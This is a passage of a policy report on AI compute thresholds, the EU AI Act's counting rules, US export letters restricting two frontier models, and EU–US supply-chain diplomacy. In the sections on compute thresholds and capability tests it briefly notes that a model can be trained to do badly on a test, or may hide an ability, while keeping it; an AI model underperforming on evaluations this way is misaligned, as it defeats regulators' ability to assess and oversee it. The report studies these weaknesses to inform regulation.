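
None of the controls in force depends on how much compute a developer used to train a particular model.

### What the EU's dual-use list covers

The Commission's 2025 update of the EU's common dual-use list, which took effect in November that year, added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment, and certain advanced computing chips and assemblies, such as programmable logic devices. The list contains no equivalent of the American entry for model weights and no threshold for training compute.

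AI chips are harder to place on the list because its older entry for fast computers, taken from the Wassenaar Arrangement, measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for precise simulations. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the American score for AI chips counts speed at those lengths. A chip or server can therefore need a licence under American law without being covered by the European entry for fast computers.

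The EU can still stop some exports of unlisted items. Under Article 4 of the dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. In principle, the item could be a file of model weights. But the regulation defines military end use narrowly, mainly as building the item into military equipment or using it to develop or produce such equipment, so using a model to plan military operations might not count.

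A member state could also add model weights to its national export control list, as the Dutch government did with chipmaking machines. The AI Act sets conditions for models on the EU market but does not require a licence to send their weights abroad.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched days earlier. The ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it also covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

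The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive by letter under its export control powers. US law lets the bureau tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first adding the item to a public list. The bureau used such letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* places the directive after an executive order of 2 June.

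The department cited national security as its reason. On 30 June it withdrew the restrictions in a second letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, re-exports or deemed exports of either model.

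Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

When the department sent the first letter, its regulations still included the compute threshold for model weights, but the department was not enforcing it. The two controls differed in almost every respect.

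| Question | Model-weights entry of January 2025 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations | Two named models |
| What did it restrict? | Sending the weights abroad | Any foreign national's access to the models |
| Were allies exempt? | Mostly, if they were among the 18 partners | No |
| Were the developer's foreign employees exempt? | Yes, if they had permanent jobs | No |
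| Could a developer predict it? | Yes, by counting operations | No |
| Did the department enforce it? | No | Yes, for 18 days |

The United States therefore controlled two specific models without mentioning a compute figure in any published statement. It may have controlled them because of their capabilities, since they were Anthropic's most powerful models and it is hard to see why the government would have worried about foreigners using weaker ones. But the department did not publish a capability threshold or a test result that the models had exceeded.

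When they lifted the controls, officials seem to have judged the models' capabilities and safeguards together, as they would under a risk threshold, but they did not say how much risk was too much. Nobody reported that Anthropic had made the models less capable in those 18 days. The company promised better security, and the department then reassessed the risk of diversion.

With this approach, officials can act within days, restrict a dangerous model that took relatively little compute to train, and leave a large but harmless model alone. However, another developer cannot tell from the letter whether its next model will face the same restrictions, and a foreign government has no rule to copy.

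### How the forums' work compares with these controls

There is little sign that the OECD, GPAI or the Council influenced any of these controls. The bureau took its definition of model weights from Biden's 2023 order and used the same figure of 10^26. It says it worked with other US departments and the intelligence agencies on the review behind the Diffusion Rule. Brazil and Singapore belong to GPAI, but the new chip licence requirements of November 2026 still applied to them.

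The US has also moved away from the shared vocabulary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for AI chips, after the Trump administration's new name for AI.

The US and the EU also used compute thresholds in different areas of law. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the only remaining US federal threshold was in the unenforced export rule. The EU has a threshold in the AI Act but none in its export controls.

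| Forum's output | Same words as the export controls? | Same classes of model? | Same trigger number? | Same legal consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition and classification framework | Partly: US and EU laws define AI in similar words, but export rules use their own technical terms | No: the framework sorts systems by use | No | No |
| OECD survey on thresholds | Partly: it covers training compute | No | No: the OECD proposed no figure | No |
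| GPAI's projects | No clear link | No | No | No |
| G7 reporting framework, run by the OECD | Partly: it also covers the security of model weights | Loosely: the G7's code is for the most advanced systems | No | No: reporting is voluntary |
| The Council's list of AI terms | Partly: it defines general AI terms | No | No | No |
| The Council's export control group | Yes, for dual-use trade in general | No: it had no category for AI models | No | Similar bans on technology for Russia, but none on AI models |

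## 2025 and 2026: why the same number means different things in different laws

While the United States was abandoning its federal compute thresholds, California, New York and South Korea adopted their own. All three chose 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's revoked order, and the EU kept its threshold at 10^25. The three 10^26 laws still cover different companies and impose different duties. Laws also differ on which operations to count, which can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.

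### Three laws at 10^26

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

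New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing had cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law and replace the cost condition with a revenue condition. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Korean officials said in January that no existing model met all the conditions, and promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

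| Law | Threshold | What counts | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose AI model | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Nearly all computation that adds to the model's capabilities before release | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model |
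| California | More than 10^26 operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Revenue above $500 million for the safety framework | Publish information and a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations | Largely as in California | Revenue above $500 million for the safety framework | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
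| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations | Cumulative training compute | Advanced technology and a potentially serious effect on people | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for accidents |

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the EU, it has all the duties for models with systemic risk. In California and New York, it does not have to publish a safety framework, but it would have to if its revenue rose above $500 million, even if the model stayed the same. In South Korea, its duties depend on how officials judge the technology and its effects.

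### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model in phrases such as "significant generality", which do little to help a small developer tell whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a compute threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

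The figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble on models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. Two of them show why it preferred compute to a limit on parameters. The first has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and the second has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

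6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model is above the threshold and the larger one is below it.

The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised the figure because several examples behind the draft were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

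Training compute alone does not determine whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. For example, the guidelines exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, because it does one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's compute before pre-training starts and to submit a notification within two weeks if the estimate is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they got it. Compute used after release also counts. If a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to improve it, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission then.

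A developer that contests the classification can submit actual or forecast test results to show that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of what the law requires of such models. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission promised that, during the first year, it would treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet kept every commitment (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

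### The one-third rule

Many companies retrain somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on retraining it stays well below that. But if the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold:

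10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same retraining would then make the company a provider, so developers that keep their training compute secret can create extra duties for their customers.

A company that becomes a provider in this way usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to trigger the rule and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

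### The Joint Research Centre's method for counting compute

Compute thresholds work only if developers know which operations to count. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned an outside study on how to interpret this, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The study does not represent the Commission's position.

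One of its authors, Lennart Heim, had argued a year earlier for counting only pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler gave three reasons. The research linking compute to performance dealt with pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers also repeat fine-tuning so often that measuring it each time would be impractical.

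The second reason soon weakened. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

The first of the study's three proposed rules is to count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, along with computation that produces training data specific to that model as it learns. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero generated its training data by playing against itself, using about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the learning would omit more than 99% of this computation.

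The study makes an exception for synthetic data that other developers could also use. It compares such data to text written by people and would not count the computation used to generate them, though it acknowledges that the Act's preamble suggests counting it.

The second rule is to estimate the total twice. One estimate uses the parameters and tokens. The other uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

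In this formula, N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The Commission's guidelines apply the same formula to a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at an assumed 50% of top speed:

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The study found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average for 23 models with enough published information. It recommends taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means differ by about 1%.

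Under the third rule, developers do not have to track minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

The Commission adopted the general approach but not all the details.

| Item | Study for the Joint Research Centre | Commission guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
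| Generating private synthetic data | Not counted if other models could use the data | Counted, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Several existing models built into one | The largest model's compute | The compute of all of them |
| Method | Average of two estimates | Any method the developer believes accurate to within 30% |

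The different ways of counting compute in the row on combined models can change the total tenfold. If a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 2 × 10^24 under the study's approach and 2 × 10^25 under the guidelines, excluding any further training. The study acknowledges that its approach could let developers hide compute, but reports no evidence of anyone doing so.

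### One model, four totals

Take a developer that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. If all three count, the total is:

(7 + 2.5 + 1.5) × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler proposed | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Study for the Joint Research Centre, if other models could use the synthetic data | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
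| Commission guidelines, if the developer publishes the synthetic data | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission guidelines, if the developer keeps the data private | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The developer could thus stay below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, without making the model less capable. The Commission made the exemption because nobody can reliably tell such data from other text once they are on the internet.

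The permitted error matters as much as the definition here. With a 30% margin, an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP allows for a true value of up to 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could therefore estimate the lower figure in good faith and not notify the Commission.

The same problem arises at the 10^26 threshold. If the developer uses ten times as much compute at every stage, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations including the compute used to generate synthetic data, and 9.5 × 10^25 without it. California's law mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not data generation, so a court could read "training run" as including or excluding it.

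The largest differences arise when a model was developed using earlier models. In the earlier example of the American export rule, model B's total was 1.15 × 10^26 operations, including 7 × 10^25 from training model A, the private model that generated some of its data. The Commission's guidelines mention the computation used to generate such data but not the training of the model that generated it, so model B's total in the EU would apparently be 4.5 × 10^25.

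### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter partly because the alternatives come too late. Regulators can test a model's capabilities only once it exists and count its users only after release.

They also consider a compute threshold hard to evade. A developer that cuts training compute to stay below the threshold will normally get a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous. By contrast, a company could train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect.

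Heim and Koessler think most rules on AI should not depend on training compute, but they would allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them later. For example, a developer might have to protect the weights of any model above the threshold until tests showed that the model was harmless.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024, and the company's policy paper draws on it. Cohere notes that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the link between the measure and the harm is clear. For example, doctors know that a very low birth weight is dangerous. The link between training compute and harm is less clear because many other factors affect it, including data quality, model design, later fine-tuning and how people use the model.

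The paper's most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than twenty times as many parameters. But parameters are not compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

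Falcon used about five times as much compute and was still the weaker model. This supports Hooker's argument, though less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

Cohere also fears that thresholds would lead developers to game the compute count and distract regulators from present harms. The synthetic data example shows that gaming is a realistic worry. The risk of distraction depends on whether a government also regulates particular uses of AI, as the EU does with credit scoring.

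Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, and Cohere accepts that compute can be measured and that outsiders can check it. They still disagree about whether such a crude measure is good enough for a regulator to use when choosing which developers to examine first.

### Less compute for the same capability

Evidence since 2023 confirms that developers can reach a given capability with less and less training. A model once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In an experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, specialised training on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%. This extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Such small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

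This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a threshold to mark a fixed level of danger. Regulators would have to keep lowering the figure, which would bring more and more small companies under the rules.

It matters less if the aim is to find the most advanced models. Developers have so far tended to use efficiency gains to do larger training runs rather than to spend less, so the most capable models have generally remained among those trained with the most compute. The European Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, while California's law provides no equivalent power over individual models.

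### Computation spent when people use a model

Computation used after training poses a harder problem. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that if a model that answers at once needs 10^26 training operations to reach a capability, a model that does much more work on each question might need only 10^24. The second model would fall below every threshold for the most advanced models.

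Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but the law does have this gap. Ansari finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one accounts for this computation. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea also depend on training.

*Beyond Training* lists three other ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand an existing model. The Commission's guidelines address much of this by counting the compute used to produce any weights a developer reuses. They can't count compute during use in the same way, because it varies by customer and the developer doesn't know the total in advance.

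Erben and colleagues would leave it out of the threshold for that reason. This is a sensible counting rule, but it means a low training compute figure is weaker evidence that a model is harmless than it was when Heim and Koessler wrote their paper. Regulators could respond by testing models with as much reasoning time and as many tools as customers can buy.

### Who checks the figures

One of the main arguments for compute thresholds is that outsiders can verify a model's compute. But according to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and none has set up an independent technical check.

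Erben and colleagues describe several ways a regulator could better check the compute that developers declare. It could compare the estimate based on parameters with the one based on hardware and ask about large differences. It could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected, which would be enough to estimate the maximum compute used in a training run. Employees could also report false figures under existing EU whistleblower protections.

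The EU's main obstacle is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission would need help from other governments, particularly the US government, to get records from cloud companies there. If a developer owns its data centres, the Commission has no outside cloud company to ask for records.

Self-reporting is less of a problem when a compute threshold serves as a filter than when it serves as a precise limit. A company can plausibly understate its compute by 20%, but it would find it much harder to hide a model trained with ten times the threshold, since investors, chip suppliers and hundreds of employees would know roughly what it had spent.

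### How many models will be above the thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models companies will release above each threshold. They started with the growth of all computing for AI. One source suggested that it would grow 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold, and they gave the first three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

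They then assumed that 40% of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
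| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

The counts come from the research group Epoch AI. In the median projection, the number of models above 10^25 would rise more than fivefold in under four years, and the number above 10^26 about fortyfold. Korean officials said nine months later that no model qualified. That is hard to reconcile with the count of two, unless the decree's other conditions excluded those models or the officials did not accept the estimates.

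The forecast could be too low or too high. Kumar and Manning relied on a database of notable models, which leaves out many ordinary ones, but some of the models in their forecast will never be on sale in the EU. They also guessed the future share of computing that goes into training, and their guess would be too high if companies used more of their chips to answer users' questions.

Other projections are even less certain. Projections in the study for the Joint Research Centre range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which fits the lower forecasts better than the highest.

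If the AI Office has to examine well over a hundred models, many of them several generations behind the best, the threshold will no longer work as the first filter its supporters want.

### Raising the number

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

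The Commission has moved slowly on reviewing the threshold. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10^25 when lawmakers amended the Act in July.

Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would match the number used in California, New York and South Korea. It would also exempt Llama 3.1 405B and many other older models from the strictest duties. But on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models would still exceed the new threshold by the end of 2028, about half as many as would exceed the old one. At its recent growth rate, training compute would also increase tenfold in less than two years, offsetting the change.

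### A threshold that follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast would be 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The regulator's workload would be much steadier, and nobody would have to negotiate each increase in the threshold.

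Developers would find it harder to plan if the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Suppose that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a company starts training a model with 6 × 10^25. If a rival then announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company's model falls below it, although the model is as capable as before. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time their announcements to move the threshold. The regulator would also have to know the compute of the largest model, which its developer may keep secret.

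As a compromise, regulators could calculate the threshold from the largest known training run but change it only on fixed dates. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish expected ranges in advance, since a training run typically takes two to six months.

### Adding capability tests

Neither change would help with a small model that becomes dangerous through clever training or long reasoning. Regulators need to test what models can do to catch such cases. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and combining it with the number of users to find the most widely used.

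Tests have their own weaknesses. Results can change with the wording of a question, a model may hide an ability or fail to show it, and the version a company submits may not be the one it sells. Erben and colleagues propose using a varied set of tests and common instructions for running them.

Heim and Koessler's sequence of compute first and tests afterwards is probably still the best arrangement, as long as regulators can also examine smaller models that perform unexpectedly well. The AI Act already allows most of this, because developers can contest their classification with test results and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

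The internal note made the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. Developers near the threshold therefore have detailed instructions for counting their compute, but no official test score for judging whether their model is among the most advanced.

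## 2025 and 2026: the EU–US trade deal and Pax Silica

### What became of the Council

The Trade and Technology Council's ministers have not met since Leuven in April 2024. They said then that they would spend the rest of the year asking companies and other groups about the Council's future. The EU and the US then held elections, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have formally abolished the Council. They did not need to, because no treaty or law required them to keep meeting. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the Council's results could last without that legal basis. Some documents have lasted, such as the list of AI terms that the OECD still cites, but the regular meetings between officials depended on the US administration and the European Commission wanting them.

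The dialogue on testing models had a similar weakness. The European AI Office had agreed at Leuven to exchange information with the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, which the Trump administration sees as such regulation. Scientists at the two bodies could still compare tests, but their governments now had different aims for the exchange.

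The EU and the United States did not replace the Council with another permanent bilateral forum. Their next agreements on AI came out of a tariff negotiation and an American-led group on supply chains.

### The trade deal of August 2025

President Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reached a trade deal in Scotland in July 2025, after Trump threatened the EU with higher tariffs. The two sides published the details on 21 August in a joint statement on "reciprocal, fair and balanced trade". The United States agreed to limit its tariffs on most European goods to 15%, and the EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods.

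Under the trade deal, the EU intends to buy American gas and oil, as well as at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to destinations of concern. Once those requirements are in place, the United States will try to make the chip exports easier.

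If each chip cost $30,000, a rough price for an Nvidia H100, the planned purchase would come to:

$40 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 1.3 million chips

That is more than 25 times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for most countries. At top speed, 1.3 million H100s would complete 10^26 operations in less than a day. The two governments were therefore planning for a great deal of computing power in Europe, but their statement did not cover which models developers should train with it or what duties those developers should have.

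The EU's promise on security requirements is the closest it has come to accepting American export rules in advance. The promise is vague, because the two sides did not specify which requirements they meant. The American rules have since changed so much that a European government trying to keep the promise would have had to choose which version to follow. None of the current rules depends on training compute, so the EU could adopt all of them without creating a common compute threshold.

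In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the legislation needed for the EU's side of the deal. The legislation concerns tariffs and did not make the deal's passage on technology security part of EU law.

### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name combines *pax*, Latin for peace, with silica, the raw material for silicon. US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and representatives of six other countries signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American think tank, names the six as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some accounts also count the Netherlands and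 the United Arab Emirates, which took part in the first summit. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

The EU, Canada, Taiwan and the OECD attended the first summit as guests. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the roughly one-page declaration. The signatories encourage joint projects throughout the supply chain and want to reduce "coercive dependencies" on other countries. They also see a need to coordinate how they enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They do not name China, although it dominates several of the markets that worry them, such as rare earth refining.

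The Pax Silica declaration mentions frontier foundation models once, in a list that also includes transport and minerals. Its signatories did not define these models, set a compute threshold or agree on any tests. They also did not use the OECD's definition of an AI system, although the OECD attended the meeting.

The declaration creates no legal duties. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a "non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policies. The analysis presents the declaration mainly as a message about who will get the best technology. In this interpretation, allies help build the supply chain and have priority in a crisis, while other countries remain customers on terms that Washington can change.

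That reading helps explain why governments joined. The group demanded very little of them on paper, and a country that stayed out might have had to wait longer for chips.

### The argument within the EU

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join. ASML gives the Netherlands an unusually strong position in any such group, and Germany makes many of the specialised parts that chip factories need.

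France was the most prominent sceptic. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". France objected that Pax Silica would increase the EU's dependence on foreign technology suppliers, including American ones, when the EU was trying to reduce it.

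According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, France and others also wanted to know how far the Council of the EU would steer the Commission's work in Pax Silica, and how the group fitted in with the G7 and an existing agreement on critical materials. They asked for a firmer commitment to European unity because some feared that Washington would try to divide the member states.

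That fear had some basis, because the Diffusion Rule had already divided the EU's members, and Finland and Sweden had joined Pax Silica before the EU as a whole did. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the United States prefers to deal with European countries one at a time. But Finland and Sweden signed voluntarily, and governments that complain about American attempts to divide Europe have sometimes found it useful to negotiate alone.

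### The terms of the EU's signature

The Commission settled most of these questions in a statement to the Council of the EU, which Agence Europe saw. It gave the member states several assurances:

- the Pax Silica Declaration is not legally binding
- joining does not change the division of powers between the EU and its members
- the EU's laws on dual-use exports and on screening foreign investment continue to apply as before
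- the Commission will report regularly to the Council of the EU and seek its guidance, including on the group's future meetings
- the EU keeps its regulatory autonomy

The member states' ambassadors were due to approve this on 3 June 2026, and ministers were due to approve it without debate on 8 June. The Commission signed on 25 June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined the same week, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade report citing the Financial Times.

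The promise on autonomy nearly repeats a phrase that the US and the EU adopted together in the 2021 Pittsburgh statement and applied to both sides. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no such clause, so the EU has to rely on the Commission's statement and on the answers the US government gave it privately.

The Commission also joined on the understanding that the August 2025 trade statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask the United States to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. But in that statement the United States promised only to try to help, and only after the EU had adopted its new security requirements.

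The EU's two positions are only just compatible. It can plan to match US security requirements, as it did in 2025, and still insist that its export control law is unaffected, as long as it makes any changes through its own procedures. In practice, this leaves the member states to decide how closely the EU follows the United States.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Less than five months later the United States proposed a broader agreement. On 15 November 2026, at a meeting Helberg had convened, ten countries signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the five working groups that they proposed:

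1. policies that favour innovation
2. adoption of advanced AI
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. secure industrial hubs
5. technology security and resilience

Neither the EU nor any of its members was among the ten. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. Freitas de Sousa (2026), in *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica*, named the French and Dutch governments among the critics, at least one of which had supported the first declaration.

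凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese summary of the European press coverage, explains why some member states objected to the definitions. "Sensitive technologies" includes software, materials and know-how as well as the parts and raw materials needed to make the products, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. These states feared that such broad terms would let Washington call almost anything sensitive and press its allies to restrict it. They asked for clearer and more objective criteria. A FLOP threshold would be one such criterion for AI models, but there is no report that anyone suggested it.

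The dispute over "superintelligence" was about what to call AI. The Trump administration uses the word as its name for AI, while most researchers use it to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The Commission wanted a note explaining that the EU took the term to mean artificial intelligence, because the AI Act already defines AI systems and a second term could cause legal confusion. The final text, which came three years after American and European experts published a common list of AI terms, has a footnote to that effect for some participants.

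The EU was also absent from San Francisco for a procedural reason. On 11 November, four days before the ceremony, the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but they did not finish coordinating among themselves in time for it to sign. The Americans expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within the week.

Even with the EU's signature, the declaration would not align export controls by itself. The ten governments agreed on principles and working groups but did not adopt a common control list or binding restrictions on China.

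### The White House accord and the Paris Call

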